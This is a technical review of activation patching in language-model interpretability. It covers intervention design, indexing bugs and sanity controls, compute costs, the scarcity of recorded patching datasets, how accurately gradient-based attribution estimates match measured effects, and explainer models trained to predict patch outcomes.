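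The counterfactual answer type has no unchanged rows in any block, even in layers 24–31, where patches at the other four types of token mostly left the output unchanged. This may be because the outcome of the patch influenced how the rows were sorted into types. Whatever the cause, these rows can't be used to test whether a method distinguishes patches that change the output from patches that don't.

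### A block-averaged patch is a different intervention

A standard patch replaces the state at one layer, and later layers then update it. At positions after the subject, those updates can bring in information about "Paris" from the original run. A block patch overwrites the state at every layer in the block, which removes those updates until the block ends. So even if patching layers 8–15 together changes the answer, patching layer 8 or any other single layer in the block might not.

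The averaging causes a separate problem because the model never computed the vector v at any layer. At layer 8, v contains some information that the model computes only by layer 15, and at layer 15 it contains a lot of intermediate information from layer 8. Even patching the Paris prompt into itself could change the answer, because the average differs from each of the eight states it replaces.

In 911 rows, patching a relation word such as "capital" in the first eight layers changed the output, even though both prompts contain the same relation words. The change could come from information about Rome that had already reached those words, or from the averaging. Running the same block patch with the original prompt as its own source would help distinguish between these explanations.

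Zhang and Nanda patched neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL together, each with its own saved output, and compared the effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint patch's peak effect was 1.40 times as high as the sum's peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that a joint patch may block corrupted information from flowing through the patched layers, or that several layers may do something together that none of them does alone. They recommend patching single layers first.

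The rows from Li and colleagues correctly record the intervention they ran, as long as the code worked. Researchers can use these rows to test whether an explainer predicts the result of a block-averaged patch. To test a method that scores individual layers, they would have to run the pairs again, one layer at a time.

### How a wrong index can look like a finding

A comment in the TransformerLens file *ActivationCache.py* warns that keeping track of indexes and dimensions will be the biggest source of bugs. These errors are easy to miss because the code still runs and produces numbers.

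*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compares what happens inside a model when a question is followed by a correct or an incorrect one-token answer. For example, a question about which number to dial for an ambulance in the US is followed by either 911 or 999. Marín copied the residual stream from the run with the correct answer into the run with the incorrect one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored.

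In StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, average recovery was 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late ones, and it was just as complete in the earliest. On one group of questions it reached 1.38. An indexing error produced these values, which could have been misread as evidence that every layer carries the whole answer. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name in the software, so the code's index for the saved activations didn't match its index for the layers being patched. As a result, the code inserted activations from late in the model's computation at every layer. Marín excluded the model from the conclusions and corrected the code, which now saves and replaces activations at the same point in the model.

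Marín rejects the result, arguing that a patch at the first layer can't supply the later computation and that recovery can't exceed 1. Neither claim holds in general. The layers after a patch still run, so they can do the later computation, and a normalised effect can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots.

A better reason to reject it is that the results vary widely between questions, when recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer, apart from rounding. The two runs in this experiment differ only in their last token, and a transformer's state at earlier positions doesn't depend on later tokens. Once the last position has the state from the correct run, everything after that point is therefore identical to the correct run. A patch at any earlier position would have had no effect. The averages are near 1, close to what a correct patch would give, but the standard deviation between questions is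 0.80 in the middle layers and 0.89 in the late ones.

The same argument casts doubt on the results that Marín kept. Average recovery was about zero for LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 for Mistral 7B, both with standard deviations of nearly 1. A correct patch at the last token should have given full recovery in these models as well, so the code for them probably contains an error too. Marín instead reads the LLaMA-2 result as showing that no single layer is decisive.

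Earlier versions of Marín's code had another fault. The library that ran the models attached its own functions to each layer to collect activations, and these interfered with the patching function. Sometimes the program crashed, and at other times it returned invalid values without a warning.

### Controls that catch these errors

A few cheap controls would catch most of these mistakes:

- Patch a prompt into itself. For a standard patch, the effect should be 0 at every layer and position. With the StableLM-2 error, activations from the wrong layer would have changed the output immediately.
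- Patch a place where the effect must be 1, such as the final position after the last layer. A prompt patched into itself can't reveal a patch that never took place, because the output stays the same in that case too.
- Patch a position that comes before the first difference between the prompts. The effect should be 0, since both runs have the same state there.
- Print the tokens at the patched position in both prompts. A prompt always lines up with itself, so the first control won't detect a pair whose tokens are misaligned.
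- Repeat the unpatched run after the loop has finished. If the output differs clearly from the first run, a patch may still be attached.

Repeated runs also show how small an effect can be before it is lost in numerical noise. A model's logits can change slightly when the low-level code that does the arithmetic changes, even if the weights and input stay the same. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measures this disagreement by subtracting one set of logits from the other and taking the largest change minus the smallest. Only this range matters, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference between two tokens can't shift by more than the range, so if repeated runs have a range of 0.05, a patching effect of 0.03 could be noise.

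Patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt tests whether the insertion itself disturbs the model, which may happen even if the activation doesn't carry the information of interest. Kumaran and colleagues measured this disturbance by moving the activation at the line break after the answer from one question to another. In some swaps, the model had been equally confident about both questions, so any effect had to come from other differences between them. In the rest, the model's confidence had been high for one question and low for the other.

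Swaps between different confidence levels moved the model's rating towards the source question's rating, and by more than the equal-confidence swaps disturbed it. The effect was largest at layer 26, and the same swap one token later did not produce it. Without the equal-confidence swaps for comparison, counting changed ratings would not have separated the transfer of confidence from ordinary disruption.

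## Why are recorded patching effects scarce?

Each row in a patching dataset takes one run of the model, and the number of rows grows quickly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so patching the residual stream after each layer at each position of a 25-token prompt takes 32 × 25 = 800 runs. For 1,000 prompt pairs of that length, that makes 800,000 patched runs, plus two unpatched runs per pair.

That count does not separate individual heads or neurons. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. Researchers can also patch a single connection, which carries one component's output to a later component. A model of this shape has about 1.6 million connections, counting each head's three inputs (query, key and value) separately.

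The times below are rough estimates based on two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives 250 runs a second.

| What each run patches | Runs per pair | Runs for 1,000 pairs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer, at one position | 800 | 800,000 | 53 minutes |
| One attention head, at one position | 25,600 | 25.6 million | 28 hours |
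| One connection, at all positions together | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion | 74 days |
| One MLP neuron, at one position | 11.5 million | 11.5 billion | 17 months |

Even if real software were ten times slower, the whole sweep in the first row would take about nine hours, so computing time can't be the main reason residual-stream records are rare for short prompts and models of this size.

Compute is a much bigger obstacle for the finer components. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues found it intractable to patch every connection exactly in their larger models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls exact patching prohibitive at scale because the compute required grows in proportion to the number of components. Even integrated gradients, an approximation that averages gradients taken at several points between the two activations, needs about 25 GPU-days per task on models with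 8 billion parameters or more.

Longer prompts also take more computation, because they need more runs and each run takes longer. A 1,000-token prompt is 40 times as long as the one in the example, so a full sweep needs at least 40 × 40 = 1,600 times the computation. The 53 minutes in the first row would become 59 days.

Researchers usually avoid patching every component by scoring them all with an estimate that takes little compute, then patching only those with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to find important components, but the resulting measurements are a poor test of the estimate. If it wrongly gave a component a low score, nobody patched that component, so the error doesn't appear in the data.

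### Why most pairs come from templates

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call constructing well-formed prompt pairs "the practical bottleneck" that has kept this work mostly limited to a few standard tasks. Of the library's 13 methods for finding circuits, 11 need prompt pairs. The other two use only the original prompts, so they can't supply patching effects.

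Templates make counterfactual prompt pairs easier to build. For the template "X is the capital of", a table of capitals and their countries supplies both the replacement word and the new answer, while the rest of the sentence stays the same. If every capital in the table is a single token, the prompts in each pair align token by token. Fifty such capitals give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs.

However, those 2,450 pairs contain only 50 facts, all in the same sentence form, so the number of pairs overstates how much of the model's behaviour the dataset covers.

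Ordinary text is much harder to use. In "She moved to Paris in the spring to be near her", replacing "Paris" with "Rome" doesn't change the likely next word, so there is no difference in answer between the two runs for a patch to transfer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on natural text, but it covers only 20 sentences, all containing an embedded question or similar clause.

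CircuitKIT automates part of the work. A user can write a template over the columns of an existing dataset, or let the software swap a name for another of the same type. By default, it drops pairs whose token counts differ. It also runs eight core checks before the search begins, including whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the two prompts' scores differ enough.

Automatic swaps still need checking, because a replacement of the right type can leave the prompt without a correct answer. "Lyon" is a city like "Paris", but no country correctly completes "Lyon is the capital of". Some tasks have no obvious second prompt. For this reason, Seth and colleagues exclude one of their 16 built-in tasks, a test of whether models follow instructions, from circuit discovery.

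### How filtering shrinks a dataset

The need for token alignment can rule out a whole dataset for a particular model. When researchers use MIB's addition problems to find circuits, each two-digit number must be a single token. Gemma-2 tokenizes each digit separately, so none of the problems meet this requirement.

In other cases, filters remove some of the pairs. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines whether models guess what a drug does from parts of its name. Each set contains a prompt with a real drug name and three variants with partly or fully made-up names. Within a set, all four prompts had to have the same number of tokens, as did all four names. The probability also had to differ by more than 0.1 between the real name and the fully made-up one. These filters left 168 sets.

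Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly can remove nearly all of a dataset. GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 0.06 or less on MIB's multiple-choice and ARC science questions. Of about 7,500 ARC questions, at most 450 can therefore serve as original prompts, and the model must also answer their counterfactuals correctly. Random guessing among four options would score 0.25, so the model probably often fails to produce an option label.

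GPT-2 small is also among the models that need the least compute to patch. Large sweeps are practical on small models, but these models can't do many of the tasks that researchers want to study. The models that can do them need far more compute per run.

Some experiments need the model to fail on one prompt in the pair. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) uses school maths problems that a model solves in their original form but gets wrong when the wording is rearranged. It copies activations from the successful run into the failing one to test whether the model then answers correctly. A model that solves both versions would leave no pairs to patch, so this kind of dataset shrinks as models improve. The paper also needed human annotators to check and correct the word categories used in its analysis.

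### Why old records don't fit new models

A patching record holds for one model, one prompt pair and one way of scoring the output. Researchers can often reuse the prompts with another model, but they have to measure the effects again.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows how much patching effects can change between models of the same family. The experiment tests whether a model writing verse prepares its rhyme in advance. In one pair of prompts, the original line ends in "bliss" and the counterfactual line ends in "joy". After a patch at that last word, the model's next line ended in "toy", which rhymes with "joy", although the model had been given the line ending in "bliss".

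The peak effect of this patch was barely distinguishable from zero in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. It was 0.48 at 4 billion, 0.54 at 8 billion, 0.73 at 14 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. These results come from only five pairs, and the 95% interval at 4 billion is 0.25 to 0.72, so the smaller differences between model sizes may be noise. But effects recorded in the 1.7-billion model would clearly be poor predictors of those in the 32-billion model.

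Further training can also make a model's recorded patching effects out of date. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the base version of OLMo 2 with a fine-tuned version by copying activations from one into the other. On a set of textbook summaries, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations for the summary left the base model's score between −0.17 and −0.05 at all 12 layers tested. Inserting its activations for the tokens after the summary lowered the base model's score to −0.59 at layer 14.

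In OLMo 2, then, the change was in how the model processed the later tokens. But in Apertus, another model in the study, activations for the text did contribute to the difference in the layers below 14. Researchers can't know in advance which records fine-tuning has left intact, so they can't assume that they can keep the old records for the summary and redo only the rest.

Broad patterns sometimes carry over from one model to another. *What's in a Name?* analyzed drug names in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and repeating the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave very similar results about which layers and tokens mattered. This agreement is useful evidence about the mechanism, but establishing it required a second set of patches.

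The choice of score also limits reuse, but this limit is easier to avoid, because saving the logits of every token would make it possible to compute any score based on the next token. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, this would take about 205 gigabytes for the 800,000 rows in the first example, compared with 3.2 megabytes for the logits of just the two competing answers.

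Researchers also publish many measured effects only in summary. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), for example, presents its results as heatmaps and tables of numerical contributions. A heatmap that averages over 1,000 prompt pairs at each of 32 layers and 25 positions reduces 800,000 measurements to 800. An average of 0.5 could mean that every pair had an effect of 0.5, or that half had an effect of 1 and half had none. A method that predicts effects for individual prompts needs the separate measurements.

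A common file format would help. CircuitKIT's format for its own results stores the model, the task, the method and its settings, and a score for each component. Each score covers a whole task, though, so the format doesn't replace a table with a row for every prompt pair, layer and position.

### What is publicly available

Most public resources supply the prompts and leave the patching to the user. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can find activations that control a model's grammar. Its paired sentences differ in a feature such as whether the subject is singular or plural, which changes the word that should follow. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers facts about entities such as cities. It tests whether a method can change one attribute, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak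 there.

Other resources, such as InterpBench and *AgenticInterpBench*, supply models with planted circuits. *AgenticInterpBench* tests whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a known circuit do.

| Resource | What it supplies | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Prompts to pair up | Facts such as the country of a capital |
| CausalGym | Prompt pairs | Sentences with a controlled grammatical difference |
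| RAVEL | Prompts to pair up | Entities with several attributes each |
| MIB | Prompt pairs and a planted circuit | Four tasks with fixed counterfactuals, and one model with a known circuit |
| InterpBench | Planted circuits | 86 small transformers |
| *AgenticInterpBench* | Planted circuits | 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, and one hand-labelled circuit from Llama-3-8B |
| Li and colleagues | Recorded effects | The patched answer for each token and block of layers |

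Only the last of these is built around recorded patching effects, and it is small compared with the estimates above. Its Llama-3.1-8B portion has 19,054 rows, about as many as a single-layer sweep of 24 prompt pairs would produce before filtering.

Judging by the table, well-known resources for testing interpretability methods mostly contain prompts or planted circuits, so anyone who needs effects for a particular model will probably have to measure them. The table covers only seven resources and is not a complete survey. Recorded effects can be in a paper's code repository without appearing in any list of datasets, and new benchmarks keep appearing, such as *PatchBench* (2026), which is about the collateral damage that patching causes.

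Some researchers get their ground truth in other ways. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues say that a lack of ground-truth labels makes it harder to train models to describe their own behaviour. So they fine-tune copies of a model to have known behaviours, such as downplaying medical problems, and use those behaviours as the labels.

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) collects the effects of prompt edits. Its system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model, then changes the prompt to find the cause. These edits don't have to preserve the number of tokens, and testing one doesn't require a separate run for every layer and position. The resulting data can cover much more varied prompts than the templates used for patching, but like CEBaB, it contains no patching effects.

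## How closely do gradient estimates match measured patching effects?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching measures, which is how much the output score changes when a patch replaces one activation. Because both methods target the same quantity, any gap between the estimate and the measured effect is an error in the estimate, regardless of what the effect implies about the model's mechanism. This makes checking attribution patching the clearest use of patching records.

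### The estimate and its error

Choose one component, and let M(a) be the model's output score when that component's activation is a. The counterfactual run supplies a different activation, a + δ, where δ is the change. Activation patching measures

effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

This is the raw change in the score, so a patch that lowers the score has a negative effect here.

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. If that rate stayed the same all the way from a to a + δ, multiplying it by the change would give the effect exactly. Attribution patching uses this product:

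estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

For a vector, this means multiplying each entry's gradient by that entry's change and adding up the results. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every component in the model on a prompt pair. Nanda, who introduced the technique, calculated that for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, estimating the effect of every attention head at every position takes about 30,000 times less computation than measuring it.

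In practice the rate usually changes along the way. Taylor's theorem shows what the estimate leaves out:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes. The second-order term ½ δᵀHδ grows with the square of the size of the change δ, and the remainder grows roughly with its cube.

Suppose M(a) = a², where a is a single number, and a patch changes a from 1 to 3. The measured effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the gradient estimate is 4, half the measured effect. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it gives exactly 8 because a² has no higher-order terms. Patching from 3 to 1 has an effect of −8, but the gradient estimate is −12, so the same function can lead the gradient to underestimate or overestimate the size of the effect.

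The second-order correction fails if the curve is flat where the patch starts. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. An attention head's weight on a token follows this curve when only that token's match score changes. Suppose a patch lowers the match score from 8 to −2. The attention weight drops from 0.9997 to 0.119, an effect of −0.88. But the gradient at 8 is only 0.00034, so the gradient estimate is −0.0034, about 260 times too small. The second-order term adds −0.017, so the corrected estimate is only −0.02.

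Splitting the change into smaller steps gives a much more accurate estimate. Taking five steps of −2, and recalculating the gradient and second derivative at the start of each, gives a total of −0.95, which is within 8% of the true effect.

### How to score the agreement

Researchers compare estimates with measurements in several ways, and these can disagree about which method is best. Suppose patching five components gives the measured effects below, and three methods estimate them with different kinds of error:

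| | Measured | Halves every effect | Misses B | Reorders the small effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Component B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Component C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Component D | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Component E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 0.195 | 0.152 | 0.040 |
| Pearson correlation | – | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
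| Kendall rank correlation | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Overlap of the two largest | – | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of all component pairs that the estimates put in the right order, minus the share they put in the wrong order.

The method that halves every effect has the largest error but perfect scores on the other measures, because neither correlation depends on scale. The method that reorders the small effects has the smallest error but the worst rank correlation, because swapping 0.05 and 0.10 lowers rank correlation as much as swapping two large effects. Only the method that misses B would make a researcher overlook an important component, yet it has neither the largest mean error nor the worst rank correlation.

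The right way to compare gradient estimates with measured patching effects depends on how the estimates will be used. If they are used to choose which components to patch exactly, the most important measure is the overlap between the components with the largest estimates and those with the largest measured effects. If they are used to fill gaps in a dataset, they need the right size and sign. Rankings often use absolute values, so an estimate of +0.3 counts as a perfect match for an effect of −0.3.

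### Where the gradient goes wrong

In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching was accurate for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, so the gradient is more likely to vary between the original and patched activations. LayerNorm makes this worse by rescaling the residual stream to a fixed length before it becomes each layer's input.

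A two-number vector can illustrate the problem. Let (1, 0) stand for "France" and (0, 1) for "Italy", and let the score be the first number minus the second, after rescaling the vector to length 1. Patching from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes the score from 1 to −1, an effect of −2. At (1, 0), slightly changing the first number changes only the vector's length, which rescaling undoes, so the gradient for that number is zero. The gradient estimate therefore includes the effect of adding "Italy" but not of removing "France", and comes to −1 rather than −2.

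In this example, treating the scaling factor as a constant makes the estimate exact. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea along with similar rules for other nonlinear parts of the network. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the components. It still takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

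One study compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one task with three sentence templates, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size.

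Earlier, in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced many of the effects that attribution patching misses to two causes. One is saturated attention, as in the sigmoid example. Their improved method, AtP\*, changes a head's input, computes the new attention weights exactly, and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. In the sigmoid example, it would compute the full 0.88 drop in attention and then estimate the effect of that drop on the output.

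The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1.00, so the average is no longer near zero.

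Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They meant the estimates only for choosing which components to patch exactly, so they evaluated how well the estimates ranked components, not how closely they matched the size of the effects. To check for missed components, they patched random groups of components with low estimates and calculated an upper limit on the effects they could have missed. They doubted that gradients would work well for whole layers and suggested ordinary patching there.

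### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang estimate the missing second-order term directly. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute for every component, but the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product with δ, which a second backward pass provides. They also use a multi-step version that divides the change into K equal steps, as in the sigmoid example. The upper bound on its remaining error is proportional to 1/K².

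The comparison between gradient estimates and exact patching covers models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The main measure is top-5 relative error, which averages the absolute errors on the five components with the largest measured effects, then divides that average by the range of the measured effects. If effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five estimates are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 20%.

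These are some of the results for attention heads. The "names" task uses sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the "years" task is to give the year a war ended.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
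| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

Five steps removed 82% of the error on names in Llama-3.1-8B but only 8% on facts, where the estimates for the most important heads were still off by almost half the range. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on names because the activations changed so much that the second-order term overshot.

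The prompts may explain part of the difference between tasks. For names, Zhang and Wang used matched sentences with the names swapped. For facts and years, they replaced the third token with a random one, which can turn the prompt into nonsense. They also tested 49 matched factual pairs, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, where the one-step correction reduced the mean absolute error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. But that average covers all heads, most of which matter little, so it can't show whether matched prompts would also fix the errors on the top five heads.

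How closely gradient estimates appear to match measured patching effects depends heavily on the error measure, and the median alone can be misleading. On 55 factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median relative error over all heads was 4.1%, while the top-5 relative error was 68.65%. The one-step correction cut the median by 72% but the top-5 error by only about 4%.

The type of component matters too. These are median errors in Pythia-410M:

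| Component | Gradient only | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| MLP neurons, after their nonlinear function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| MLP neurons, before it | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Gradient estimates are least accurate for the residual stream. Its patching effects also take the least compute to measure exactly, so there is little reason to estimate them for short prompts. Gradients are more useful for heads and neurons.

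Zhang and Wang argue that earlier fixes misidentified the source of the error. A natural correction for a neuron, based only on the curvature of its own nonlinear function, produced errors above 750%. They found that the curvature of the whole network downstream was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

In a test of Pythia-410M on 20 prompts, AtP\* reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%. GIM, a gradient method designed mainly to find good circuits, reduced it to 2.6%, and the one-step correction reduced it to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe its treatment of cancellation differently than Kramár and colleagues do, so the original might have a different error.

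### A head that the gradient missed

A large estimation error can change which heads seem to belong in a circuit. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11) helps detect that a name has occurred twice. Over 50 sentences, its measured effect was 0.765, which ranked 7th among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

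The uncorrected estimates identified 19 of the 20 most important heads, missing only L4H11. The corrected estimates identified all 20. Kendall's rank correlation changed only from 0.568 to 0.567 because it compares pairs across all 144 heads, and few of those pairs include L4H11. Although the correction put L4H11 in the top 20, a dataset that recorded its effect as 0.404 would still be wrong by almost half.

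Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score that could flag such cases without exact patching. The score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. It is 1 in the a² example, about 5 in the sigmoid example and 1.32 for L4H11. They recommend distrusting estimates with a score above 0.3.

In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. These figures imply that an unflagged estimate had about a 3% chance of being that wrong, so the score is more reliable for ruling out large errors than for identifying them.

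The score requires the same second-order term as the correction, which limits how much computation it saves. Anyone who has calculated the score for every component can add the correction everywhere. The score is more useful for deciding where to use extra steps or an exact patch.

### Errors that more steps don't remove

Curvature probably can't explain all the error that remains on factual prompts. Integrated gradients, the averaging method, should match the measured effect if it uses enough points between the two activations. But for facts in Gemma-2-2B, it still had an error of 40.57% with ten points, almost the same as the 40.66% from the five-step correction.

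For names in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.26% to 18.47%. The error should have fallen if it came from using too few points. Either the score changes very abruptly somewhere between the two activations, or the code for the estimates and the code for the measurements compute slightly different things.

A small patch could help distinguish these explanations. If the activation moves 1% of the way towards its counterfactual value, the measured effect should be close to 1% of the gradient estimate. In the a² example, moving from 1 to 1.02 changes the score by 0.0404, and 1% of the estimate is 0.04. A clear mismatch at this step size that numerical noise can't explain would point to an error in the code.

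One shortcut in calculating the correction can also introduce errors. Zhang and Wang describe computing the Hessian-vector product for all components together and then reading off each component's share. Each share includes interactions with changes in the other components, but when a researcher patches just one component, the others keep their original values or respond normally. For example, let M = a × b, with a and b both going from 1 to 2. Patching a alone raises M by 1, which the gradient estimate matches exactly. The joint product adds 0.5 to that estimate because it includes the change in b. Correcting components one at a time avoids this error but takes much longer.

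### Using a few exact measurements

Exact patches can also correct the estimates for components that nobody patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this with a method called Guided-AP. It relies on the errors of many components in the same prompt being similar. For one layer of MLP neurons, it works like this:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
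2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, chosen to cover the whole range from small to large estimates.
3. Take the median error of those 64 estimates.
4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing the ones with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimates for all the remaining neurons.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If five errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.20, and correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse.

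The sample in step 2 has to represent ordinary neurons. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. This is a good reason for public datasets to include a random sample of components, not just the ones that looked important.

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on names, 26% on facts and 20% on subject-verb agreement, compared with a method that used the same amount of time to patch more of the neurons with large estimates. That method's errors were already small, as the results for names on a set of 30 prompts show. Error here is the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect, so it isn't comparable with the top-5 figures.

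| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. Exact patches can run in large batches, while the second-order calculations were slow in this implementation. The second-order correction may still be useful when it can process many components together, but a fair comparison has to measure running time, not just count backward passes.

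Guided-AP can also use errors measured on earlier prompts. If a head's estimate is usually too low by a similar amount, its average error on those prompts can correct its estimated average effect on new ones. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each model and task, then tested the corrections on 100 new prompts. On the facts task, the corrections reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts.

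On names in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because it measured only the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. A head's correction therefore came from the prompts where its estimate was unusually large, and its error there may not have been typical. Suppose a head's estimates are too low by an average of 0.10 over all prompts but 0.25 over the measured ones. Adding 0.25 to every estimate would make them too high by an average of 0.15. A correction reduces the average error only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice as large.

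### A reversed sign in a robot model

Gradient estimates that closely match measured patching effects in one model may not do so in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed only the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or by replacing the named object with one that wasn't in the scene. Then they patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements. They scored the predicted movement by its error relative to a recorded demonstration.

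In GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia, the estimates and the measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In the other model, π0.5, these correlations were only 0.089 and 0.097.

The gradient estimates for π0.5 were worst for changes of direction. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small in magnitude. Leaving out the directional instructions raised the rank correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097, so the estimates were also poor for instructions that didn't involve "left" or "right".

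Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that these layers are strongly nonlinear, perhaps because of a threshold or saturation. That is plausible, but a scaling or rounding error in the gradients could also produce estimates this small. Patching 1% of the change would be a useful test here too. Whatever the cause, the near-perfect agreement in GR00T did not carry over to π0.5. Before relying on gradient estimates in a new model, researchers should patch a random sample of its components exactly and check the signs as well as the ranking.

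## Can patching records test tools that explain a model in words?

Attribution patching produces a number that can be compared directly with the measured effect, while an explainer model produces a sentence, such as "the most likely output would change to Italy". Patching records can also be used to grade these sentences if they include the patched model's answer. Interpreting the grade is harder, because an explainer can be right about many patches without using the activation.

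### Training a model to predict patches

Li and colleagues fine-tune an ordinary language model, the explainer, on questions about single rows of their dataset. Each question contains the row's original prompt, token, block of layers and vector, and the correct answer is the row's sentence about the outcome. The vector isn't text, so they insert it where the encoding of a word would normally go. They don't give the explainer the counterfactual prompt.

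Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B served both as targets, the models being explained, and as explainers. Exact match is the percentage of test rows for which the whole reply is correct, including the answer it names. Macro F1 measures only the choice between "changed" and "unchanged".

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 |
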